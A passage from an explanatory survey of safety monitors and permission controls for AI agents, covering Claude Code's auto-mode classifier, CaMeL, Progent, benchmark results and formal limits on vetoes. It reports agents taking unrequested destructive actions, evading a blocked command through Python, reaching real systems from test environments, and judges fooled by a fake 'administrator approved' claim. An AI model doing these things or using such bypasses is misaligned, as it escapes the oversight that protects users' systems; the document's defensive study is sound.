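| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At its strictest threshold, ProbGuard prevented nearly all unsafe runs by stopping the agent, but the agent finished only a tenth of its tasks. Warning the agent instead preserved most of the completed tasks and still cut unsafe runs by about two thirds. ProbGuard has no learned backup, so after a warning it relies on the agent to find a safer action.

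Wang and Wei also tested ProbGuard on the driving software Apollo. At a threshold of 0.3, it warned of every violation in seven scenarios and raised no false alarms on safe runs, but the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. In one collision scenario, the warning came 0.34 seconds before impact, while the car in the simplex example needs more than three seconds to stop. Higher thresholds gave earlier warnings, up to 38.66 seconds ahead at 0.7, but the false-alarm rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

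### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode puts a learned veto into everyday use. Its monitor, which Anthropic calls the classifier, is a general-purpose language model with written instructions and more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as mass deletions and sending internal data outside the company. The model itself decides whether a particular command breaks a rule.

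Not every call reaches the classifier. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit most files inside the project without a check, and the user's own rules settle some other calls. Shell commands, web requests and most remaining actions go through two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no with a single token. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter flags the action, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons before it decides.

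The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward approving an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because hostile text usually arrives through them. Without the explanations and results, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, it may have looked up the job's number or invented it.

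Anthropic tested the classifier with more and less information than this. Adding explanations and results made it worse at detecting overeager actions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page describes some later additions. The classifier now also receives the project's instruction file. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether the project contains any and passes the result to the classifier. This information about the command's consequences cannot be determined from the command alone.

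When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there was no user to ask, the original design ended the run at that point, whereas the current version leaves the action blocked and lets the agent keep working. Auto mode therefore has a monitor and an escalation rule but no separate backup policy, a lack that Pandya and colleagues criticise in other guardrails.

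Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026. Recent versions also make it the default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, with some exceptions.

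### What the error rates mean for 10,000 calls

Anthropic tested the full process on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, and the process blocked 0.4% of the acceptable ones. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5%, so the second stage removes most of the false blocks. The classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real overeager actions that staff had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%.

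The number of dangerous actions that get through also depends on what share of calls is dangerous, which Anthropic doesn't report. The table shows the expected numbers for 10,000 calls under three assumptions about that share.

| Dangerous calls | Blocked | Missed | Acceptable calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 |

If ten calls are dangerous, about five in six blocks are mistakes. That would be intolerable if each block ended the session. At the same error rate, a session with 100 calls would have a one-in-three chance of at least one false block if mistakes were independent. Anthropic says a false block usually leads to only one retry, because the agent can continue and look for another way.

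In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not asked the agent to overwrite the shared history with a forced push. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions, but every change did more harm than good. The branch deletions in its incident log involved the same kind of misunderstanding.

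The published error rates come from an earlier version whose classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The documentation now lists Sonnet 5 as the default, and Anthropic has since changed the rules, so the current rates may be better or worse.

### The classifier against human testers

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends partly on how well people do the same job. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

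Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Both missed the other 110. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after more than 50 prompts, while the classifier's rate did not fall.

This is strong evidence against relying on people to approve one prompt after another, but weaker evidence about engineers protecting their own systems, since the testers had no real project to lose. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for the study, so it is unclear how many harmless commands either side would have stopped.

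Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic sells the product and designed or commissioned all these tests, though outside firms did some of the work. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Part of that test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen. In a separate evaluation, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks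 turned off, so the veto accounts for little of that result. Willison (2026), a software developer, responded that he would like more independent confirmation.

### Tests by outside researchers

The academic study *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much higher error rates on harder tasks. It tested auto mode on 128 requests for infrastructure work in which the goal was clear but the permitted targets or risks were not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions. More than a third of all the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often made such edits instead, which could cause the same damage.

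Even among the 160 actions the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say these figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. Their test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

Wu and colleagues tested the same design on harm that the command doesn't reveal. In 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run a tool that also deleted or overwrote a protected file. The file was damaged in 62.7% of the tasks. They kept auto mode's rules and two stages but used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the result applies more to the design than to Anthropic's product.

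They then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, which used the same model. Caper first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the model what changed. Damage fell to 6.9% of tasks, and false blocks on harmless versions fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. On 682 tasks from another benchmark, SABER, Caper reduced the share that ended in harm from 14.8% to 10.0%.

These results support Pandya and colleagues' claim that a monitor has to take outcomes into account. They don't support the further claim that the monitor must be trained on outcomes, because Wu and colleagues used an ordinary language model and gave it better information. Caper's method also works only for actions whose effects can be tried out in a copy, which excludes sending an email or making a payment.

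Anthropic doesn't rely on the classifier alone. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the classifier will block pushes, but it may lose the instruction when the software shortens a long conversation. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends an explicit rule that denies the action. It also advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

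## The view that limiting an agent's authority works better than vetoing its actions

A rule that denies every push to a shared repository still leaves the agent with a credential that can push, so people who prefer to limit authority would take the credential away. This follows the principle of least privilege in computer security, which says that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. For the shop's agent, that could mean a database account that can only read, a refund tool that pays only to the original card, and a daily limit on refunds. If the limit is 500 euros, the shop can't lose more than that a day in refunds, whether the agent misunderstands a customer, follows a prompt injection or pursues a goal of its own. The developers can work out this maximum loss without predicting what the agent will do.

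Monitors that predict need much more information. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield could protect the water tank because a small model covered everything the tank might do. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that shields depend on the assumption that we know how actions affect safety, and that agents' environments "structurally violate" it.

Their paper contains no experiments. The objection is strong against a monitor that has to predict what a migration will do to the shop's live database, but weaker against MENTOR, whose shield mostly has to check which calls the staff manual allows and in which order.

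### Three layers joined by contracts

Bensalem and colleagues don't reject vetoes. They argue that no single monitor can certify an agent, because the information it needs becomes available at different times. They propose three layers and illustrate them with a care-home robot that has to visit three residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone's rest:

1. The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
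2. The operational layer compares the current situation with the conditions for which engineers certified the robot. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. It also limits the robot's authority, including which tools it may use and how long it may act before the next check.
3. The functional layer supervises the movement itself and stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor. Shields are among the techniques it can use.

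Each layer has a contract: if its assumption is true, it delivers its guarantee with a certain probability. The user layer guarantees an authorised plan, which the operational layer then assumes. The operational layer guarantees certified conditions, which the functional layer assumes. If U, O and F are the events that the three guarantees hold, then

P(safe) = P(U) · P(O | U) · P(F | U and O)

With the paper's illustrative values, the product is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857, so about one task in seven would break a guarantee even though each layer succeeds at least 94% of the time. If failing sensors reduced the second factor to 0.783, the product would fall to 0.714. Even with perfect user and functional layers, it would reach only 0.783.

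The formula doesn't assume that the layers fail independently, but it requires estimates of the conditional probabilities. Bensalem and colleagues call making these estimates an open problem. Each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, so standard statistical guarantees don't apply. A new model also requires new estimates. Engineers who know only each layer's overall success rate can still calculate the minimum probability that all three succeed by adding the rates and subtracting 2. For rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the minimum is 0.77.

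The argument that three layers are the minimum depends on continuous motion, which a controller can correct while it happens. A refund can't be corrected partway through, so the argument is weaker for the shop's agent than for a robot.

### What the halting problem rules out

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) raise a more fundamental objection to prediction in *SoK*, a survey of agent security. They claim that predicting whether an agent will take a particular sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this correctly for all programs.

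Their proof assumes that a perfect verifier exists. For any program *M* and input *w*, they construct an agent instructed to simulate *M* on *w* and delete the system's root directory if and only if *M* stops. If the verifier classifies this agent as unsafe, *M* stops, and if it classifies the agent as safe, *M* runs forever. The verifier would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

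The theorem rules out less than the claim suggests, because it concerns only a verifier that must judge every possible agent correctly in advance. A monitor can wait until the agent requests the deletion and then refuse it, without knowing whether *M* stops. A verifier can also reject every agent it cannot prove safe. It will reject some safe agents, but it won't approve an unsafe one. Withholding permission to delete anything also prevents the deletion, without anyone having to predict whether the agent will try it.

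Shi, Du and colleagues reply that checking one step at a time isn't enough, because an agent may run a harmless command that lists files in preparation for one that deletes them. But the deletion is also a tool call, so the monitor has another chance to stop it. Their reply is stronger when no single call looks wrong, for example when an agent splits a customer's private data across several ordinary emails.

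Shi, Du and colleagues also criticise fixed permissions, because an agent that may read email can use the same permission to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. They want an agent's authority to depend on how far the system can trust what the agent has read and what it plans to do. They divide this trust by the risk of the proposed action. The system runs the action if the ratio is high, leaves the decision to the user if it is middling, and denies the action if it is low. The system still checks every action, but it gives the agent less authority after the agent reads a stranger's text.

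### CaMeL keeps untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, limits what untrusted text can influence. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its design:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values such as a name or an order number.
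3. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each call, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call.

In the shop, the plan might be to extract the order number from a complaint, look up the order and refund its price. An injected line in the complaint cannot add another refund to the plan, because the model that reads the complaint doesn't write the plan.

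An injected line could still make the quarantined model return a false order number, so CaMeL also tracks where data comes from. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a plan extracts Bob's email address from a chat channel and sends him a message. An attacker could plant another address in the channel, so a policy can deny the call because the recipient came from untrusted text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary sandbox, which restricts what a program can access. If the sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still make the agent send out private data in a plausible message.

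The same policy would block the message even if the address really was Bob's. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with the attacks removed. CaMeL completed 49 tasks. In 22 others, the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and in 17, both CaMeL and an extended version blocked a plan. Only the extended version completed the last nine, mostly because CaMeL's policies also check facts such as who can read a file. They didn't test the model without CaMeL, so it is unclear how many of these tasks it would have completed on its own.

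The extended version, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It translates the plan into a finite set of states and searches for a path that breaks a rule. It assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it doesn't miss violations that depend on how often a loop repeats, but it may block safe plans. The halting problem doesn't rule out a conservative check like this, and the restricted Python makes it practical.

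CaMeLoT can also require a plan to complete any task it begins, for example by resolving or escalating every security ticket it opens. Agent-C could not make an agent close a file, but CaMeLoT can reject a plan that leaves one open. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a security agent. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, and a simplified CaMeL rejected one. They expected this result because they had chosen rules that CaMeL's checks on single calls cannot easily express.

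### Progent grants privileges for one task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent make only the calls its current task needs. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules that specify which tools and arguments are allowed. For the broken lamp, the rules might let the agent look up that order and refund up to 40 euros. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. The model writes the first rules before the agent has read any outside data, so a prompt injection cannot influence them.

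Often, though, the agent finds out what it needs only while it works. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The list tells it to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs more tools. The model proposes a new policy *P′* to replace the old policy *P*, and a solver compares *A*(*P′*) with *A*(*P*), the sets of calls that they allow:

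- If *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*), the new policy allows nothing new, and Progent applies it automatically.
- Otherwise, the new policy is an expansion, and somebody has to approve it.

Suppose one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this leads the model to propose that the agent be allowed to send email, the solver identifies the proposal as an expansion of the agent's authority, which can only shrink between approvals.

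The table shows how often attacks on AgentDojo succeeded when GPT-4o served as both the agent and the author of the rules.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First rules only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a person reviewing the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

Progent achieved the 1.0% without reducing the number of legitimate tasks completed. Because it approved every expansion of authority in that test, the result can't be credited to the proof that authority only shrinks. It is evidence that language models can write good rules for a task. Newer models resist more attacks on their own. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

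Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a person would rarely have to review one. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and carelessly approving an expansion would give the attacker the new permission. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on its rules being correct and complete.

CaMeL and Progent both still veto individual calls. They differ from auto mode's classifier mainly in timing, because they set most of the agent's permissions based on the user's request, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written.

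### What restrictions cost in coding agents

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the controls built into six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. It did not test CaMeL or Progent. The 23 tasks contained misleading instructions, for example in project files, that presented harmful actions as necessary steps. All six agents used the same model, GLM-5.2, in 2,500 runs with individual controls turned on or off. The researchers counted how many checks of the legitimate work passed and how many of the attacker's intended effects occurred.

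| Control | Work checks passed, off → on | Attack effects, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 90.9% → 66.4% | 57.1% → 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | 69.8% → 35.8% | 8.3% → 0.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 99.2% → 97.7% | 98.1% → 50.0% |
| List of forbidden commands | 94.6% → 99.8% | 41.7% → 1.3% |
| Restricted file paths | 81.6% → 81.9% | 95.0% → 46.9% |
| Permissions for external tools | 73.3% → 73.9% | 82.2% → 54.2% |

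Each control had its own tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the controls. Network isolation and read-only mode stopped nearly all attack effects but also much of the agent's work. The narrower controls interfered little with the work, and forbidding certain commands even helped it, because some attacks would have spoiled the agent's report by copying a signing key into it.

Several narrow controls left about half of the attack effects in place. In one run, Qwen Code blocked a forbidden program, but the agent then started it through Python, which was allowed. Controls of the same type also differed between products. Restricting file paths reduced attack effects from 100% to zero in Codex CLI but left them at 97.5% in Claude Code. In 2026, laboratories also reported that agents had reached real systems from misconfigured test environments. Zhu and colleagues cite such network isolation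 failures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The benchmark also tested a veto, in which a second language model reviewed the agents' permission requests. With the veto, 29.2% of attack effects occurred and 77.1% of work checks passed, compared with 95.6% and 95.4% when the agents approved everything automatically. Vetoing actions therefore also reduced the work completed, at least with this reviewer.

### When the task needs the dangerous permission

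The main objection is that an agent often needs the permission that makes it dangerous to do its job. One of Zhu and colleagues' tasks required an agent to install packages from the internet, and the installation secretly sent data to an attacker. With network isolation on, Claude Code leaked nothing, but its score on the legitimate work fell from 96% to 76% because it could not download the packages. A narrower permission might allow access only to the package registry, but a harmful package can come from there too.

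Shi, He and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only the privileges the task requires. For example, an attacker could use a product page to persuade a shopping agent to choose their product from several valid options.

The shop's developers can avoid granting some of these permissions. The agent could write a migration script for a staff member to run, or the developers could redesign some tools so that their effects are reversible. But an agent that handles refunds has to be able to pay them. Under the 500-euro limit, it could still pay twelve wrongful refunds of 40 euros every day, and preventing those requires judging each refund.

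## Can unsafe tool calls be defined by a checkable condition?

Under RSS, a car is in a dangerous situation when the gap ahead is shorter than a distance that depends on two speeds and four fixed values. Engineers may disagree about the values, but once they have chosen them, the same measurements always give the same result. Some unsafe tool calls can be defined by a condition like this, such as a refund above the order price. Others are unsafe because of what a text means or what the user intended. The case for explicit rules therefore depends on how much of the harm exact conditions can cover.

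### Three policies for one assistant

Ray uses an assistant that sends emails and makes transfers under three policies:

- The total transferred to any one recipient in a day may not exceed a cap.
- After the user revokes access, the assistant may send nothing more.
- The assistant may not email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.

The revocation policy needs a single bit of memory. The monitor sets a flag when the user revokes access and vetoes every later send. The cap needs a running total for each recipient and day. If *s* is the total so far, *v* the proposed amount and *c* the cap, the monitor vetoes the transfer when *s* + *v* > *c*, and otherwise adds *v* to *s*. With a cap of 500 euros, it works like this:

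| Proposed transfer | Total so far | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 200 euros to Anna | 0 | 200 | Allow |
| Monday, 250 euros to Anna | 200 | 450 | Allow |
| Monday, 100 euros to Anna | 450 | 550 | Veto |
| Monday, 50 euros to Anna | 450 | 500 | Allow |
| Monday, 400 euros to Ben | 0 | 400 | Allow |
| Tuesday, 100 euros to Anna | 0 | 100 | Allow |

The vetoed transfer doesn't count towards Anna's total, so the next 50 euros just fit within the cap. The date must come from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied it could label a Monday transfer as Tuesday's. If the records are correct, the check always correctly determines whether a transfer would exceed the cap. But transfers within the cap can still be unsafe, since an agent could pay 500 euros to each of twenty strangers without exceeding it.

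The personal-data policy is different, because a program can't reliably determine whether a text contains personal data. "The tall man who returned the red lamp on Friday" may identify a customer to anyone who works in the shop, but it contains no name or number for a pattern search to find. The monitor needs a judge, usually a language model, and the judge will sometimes be wrong.

### What a monitor can enforce exactly

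Ray's first theorem covers monitors that can answer every question in their rules without error. It makes two demands of them. The monitor must never let a violation through, whatever the agent proposes, and it must never interfere with a sequence of calls that complies. A monitor that decides before each irreversible call can meet both demands for exactly those policies that have two properties:

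- Every violation happens after a finite number of calls. This is what makes a policy a safety policy, as it did for shields.
- The monitor's memory is sufficient to recognise whether the calls so far comply.

A monitor can enforce any of these properties by tracking the calls and vetoing any that would complete a violation. The theorem also implies that no monitor of this kind can enforce anything else. Ray's example of a policy it can't enforce is that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. No finite record proves a violation of this policy, because an unconfirmed payment could always be confirmed later.

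When the agent proposes the payment, the monitor must allow or veto it without knowing whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, it can't take the money back. If it vetoes the payment, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed. Agent-C had the same limitation because it could not make an agent close a file.

In older theories of runtime monitoring, the monitor could solve this problem by holding the payment until the confirmation arrived. That works only if the payment can wait, in which case the shop can require confirmation before payment, which is a safety policy.

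The choice of rule language also affects whether developers can check their own rules. They might want a tool that warns them when a set of rules can never veto anything, perhaps because of a typing error. Ray proves that no such tool can work for every set of rules if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. Such a tool is possible for a more limited language whose counters only go up and are compared only with fixed numbers. That language can express caps, rate limits, revocation and authentication before access.

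The personal-data policy's logic is no harder than the cap's, so the policy would also be exact if something correctly determined whether each email contained personal data. MENTOR's labeller has this role for a company manual.

### The trade-off when a judge can err

A judge gives each proposed call a risk score, and the monitor vetoes calls that score at or above a threshold. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that for any given miss rate, the information available to the judge sets a minimum false-block rate. No rule or combination of judges can go below that minimum with the same information, although additional information may lower it. Auto mode's 0.4% false blocks and 17% misses are one point in such a trade-off between false blocks and misses.

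Developers can choose the threshold to limit the expected miss rate. They collect *n* examples of harmful calls, have the judge score them, and choose the highest expected miss rate, δ, that they will accept. They then set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)·δ rounded down. If future harmful calls resemble the examples, this guarantees an expected miss rate of at most δ.

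Suppose they have 17 examples and accept a miss rate of 10%. Then 18 × 0.1 = 1.8, so *k* is 1, and the monitor vetoes every call that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring example. If they accept only 5%, then 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, so *k* is 0. No example's score corresponds to a *k* of 0, so the method vetoes every call, which satisfies the guarantee but prevents the agent from using any tools.

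The developers would need at least 19 examples to avoid this when δ is 5%. To keep the risk for a whole session of ten calls below 5%, Ray's simplest method divides δ by ten, which raises the minimum to 199 examples. Calibrating on whole sessions avoids the division, but the developers then need sessions that resemble future ones.

### Twenty-three judges and 132 instructions

Ray tested 23 judges, including small open models, commercial models and dedicated safety classifiers, on instructions from AgentDojo. The instructions comprised 97 legitimate user tasks and 35 goals that an attacker might inject. Each judge rated how likely an instruction was to violate a safety or security policy.

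Ray calculated the probability that each judge scores a randomly chosen attacker goal higher than a randomly chosen legitimate task. Guessing gives 0.5, and the judges ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. Larger models were not consistently better. None was demonstrably better than the reference judge, Gemma-2-9B, which scored 0.81, but the sample was too small to show that the judges were equally good.

When Ray calibrated the judges for a target miss rate of 5%, all 23 blocked everything. Calibration used half of the data, which contained only 17 or 18 attacker goals, too few for the method to do anything but block everything. At a target of 10%, Gemma missed 1% of the attacker goals but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. With more examples, the method would no longer automatically block everything at 5%, but the judge would still have to distinguish attacker goals from legitimate tasks.

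Unlike a real monitor, the judges saw the instruction without the surrounding conversation, which made their task harder in one respect. A request to send money to a certain account is harmless from the user but harmful from a stranger's email. Ray therefore built 123 pairs with identical calls and instructions, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. When the judges also saw the source, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and scored both versions the same in the rest, while a half-billion-parameter model scored them the same in every pair.

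Extra text can also mislead a judge. Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rates of eight of the 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points and had no clear effect on the other three. Gemma's rate rose from 23% to 80%. The same claim would not affect the transfer cap, because the cap depends only on the amount, the recipient and the date.

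### When vetoes change later proposals

The trade-off between misses and false blocks is fixed only if a veto doesn't affect what the agent proposes next. Ray proves this with two imaginary systems that behave identically when nothing is blocked and whose judges produce the same scores. After a veto, one system makes only harmless proposals, while the other makes a new proposal that may be harmful. A monitor that must prevent all harm has to block the second system again, even when its new proposal is acceptable. Developers can't tell from records of an unmonitored agent which system they have.

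In a small worked model, a vetoed agent gets one more try, and the risk of harm may not exceed 5%. A monitor that takes its earlier veto and the earlier score into account blocks an average of 0.55 acceptable proposals per session, compared with 1.14 for a monitor that always uses the same threshold.

Ray also ran a live agent on AgentDojo tasks containing prompt injections, with 949 sessions for each monitor.

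| Monitor | Calls vetoed | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks, but only by vetoing most calls. In the 560 sessions with office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a monitor, this judge vetoed 85% of calls and reduced completed tasks from 26% to 16%. The larger judge's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

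In a repeat of 389 sessions, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge and 5 succeeded only with it. For the larger judge, the corresponding numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a judge to the veto, which can lead the agent to take a different path. Some may instead reflect variation between runs, since the model did not always behave identically. The agent was a small model that completed few tasks in any condition.

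*The Verifier Tax* (2026) found a similar drawback on customer-service tasks. Its monitors intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of sessions, but the agents often failed to find a permitted alternative before they ran out of turns.

### How many written rules a built-in control can express

Developers already write rules for their agents, so we can count how many an exact control could enforce. Many projects that use Claude Code keep standing instructions for the agent in a file called CLAUDE.md. A rule in this file is only text that the model reads, whereas a permission rule in Claude Code's settings blocks an action before it happens. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files to find how many of their security rules had a matching built-in control, such as a permission rule or a sandbox setting.

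A search for words such as "never" and "must" found 4,661 candidate instructions. A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and 144 of those (16.6%) as having a matching control. Two security practitioners then independently labelled a sample of 180 candidates without seeing the model's labels. After they settled their disagreements and the sample was weighted to match the full set, the estimate fell to 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%).

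The model's errors were mostly false matches. It often counted a control as a match because the control could block the command, even though the developer had forbidden the command only under certain conditions. A permission rule matches "Do not run rails credentials" because it can block that command. It doesn't match "Run npm publish only when cutting a release", because it can't check whether a release is under way. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no match either, because no built-in control checks the contents of a commit.

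Yan's 4.4% counts only controls that require no code, which excludes hooks and systems such as AgentSpec, so it may understate the share of rules that a program could check. The model then classified another 51.3% of the rules as checkable with added code, 20.8% as needing open-ended judgement, and 11.4% as depending on information Claude Code doesn't have. Nobody checked this classification by hand, and only about a third of the model's earlier matches had proved correct. The true share of checkable rules could therefore be anywhere from a few per cent to about two thirds.

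Whether a condition can be checked also depends on the language the rules are written in. *Brain API* (2026) describes a language that could only compare one field with one value, so it could express only 3 of 49 real governance policies. Most of the others applied to every item in a list, such as requiring all containers (packaged programs) to come from approved sources. Once rules could refer to whole lists, the language could express 28 of the 49. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports a smaller gap for access permissions, where a reference program from NIST, the US standards institute, could not check the conditions attached to 98 of 715 (13.7%).

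Even when a language can express a rule, the translation may be wrong. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to translate customer-service policies into exact rules and a separate program to remove faulty ones. The program kept only 10 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 5 of 53 for a shop. One faulty candidate turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed for authentication.

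Among calls that changed records, the surviving rules cut the violation rate from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. These rates cover only the parts of each policy that Yu and colleagues had encoded in a formal reference, so they don't measure how much of the written policy can be covered by exact rules.

Part of a policy can be checked exactly even if the rest needs judgement. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a file and email the summary to Alice. Exact rules limit the agent to reading that file and sending one email to Alice, and a language model judges only whether the email is a faithful summary. If hostile text in the file fools the model, Alice may get a bad email, but the rules still stop the agent from emailing anyone else. *Think Before You Act* (2026) similarly divides policies into code that checks dates,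 amounts and counts, and yes-or-no questions that a language model answers.

The same division helps with Ray's personal-data policy. Emails to approved recipients comply whatever they contain, so the monitor needs the judge only for emails to other people. The judge's errors would therefore affect a shop that writes mainly to approved addresses much less often than one that writes mostly to new customers.

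### What would settle the question

Yan's count gives every rule the same weight, whether or not an agent is likely to break it. A better measure would be the share of the real harm in a deployment that exact rules would have prevented. If that share is *s* and a judge misses a fraction β of the remaining harmful calls, then (1 − *s*)·β of all harmful calls get through. With auto mode's miss rate of 17%, a judge alone would miss 17 of 100 harmful calls. If exact rules stopped 60 of the 100, about 7 would get through, and if they stopped 90, about 2 would. These figures are optimistic, because the calls exact rules can't stop are probably harder for the judge.

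The closest evidence is *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran current models on them. It also classified 72 incidents that had caused real harm. In 23, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database. In another 21, it took a consequential action that a human process would have limited or sent for approval. Exact rules suit many cases of both kinds, but not all. In one rebuilt incident, the agent ran a project's ordinary tests, which erased live records because they used the production database. A rule about the text of the command would have allowed this, but separate credentials for testing would have prevented it.

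Wang and colleagues also tested defences such as lists of allowed actions, narrower credentials and spending caps. Across five models, harm still occurred in 26 of 730 sessions. They then wrote variants to get around the defences, often by changing only the form of the harmful action, and harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions. The defences came from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes, so the low rate in the original sessions partly reflects hindsight.

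Public incident catalogues can't supply the missing share either. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) found that 81 of 336 recorded cases in which an agent acted caused actual harm, but they attribute this proportion to how the records were collected, not to the risk in deployment.

A company could measure the share by writing exact rules, letting the agent work for some months, and having people who don't know the rules identify the harm from logs and complaints. It could then count how much of that harm the rules stopped or would have stopped, and how many acceptable calls they blocked. The rules would have to stay unchanged throughout, because a rule written after an incident can always be made to cover it.

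## Can the monitor trust what it observes?

An exact rule still gives the wrong result when its inputs are wrong. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a heated pool whose water must stay between 30°C and 40°C. The water is at 32°C, but the sensor reads 29°C. The rule lets the controller heat the water by up to 11 degrees, because that would bring the reading to 40°C. If it heats by the full 11 degrees, the water reaches 43°C even though the controller has obeyed its rule.

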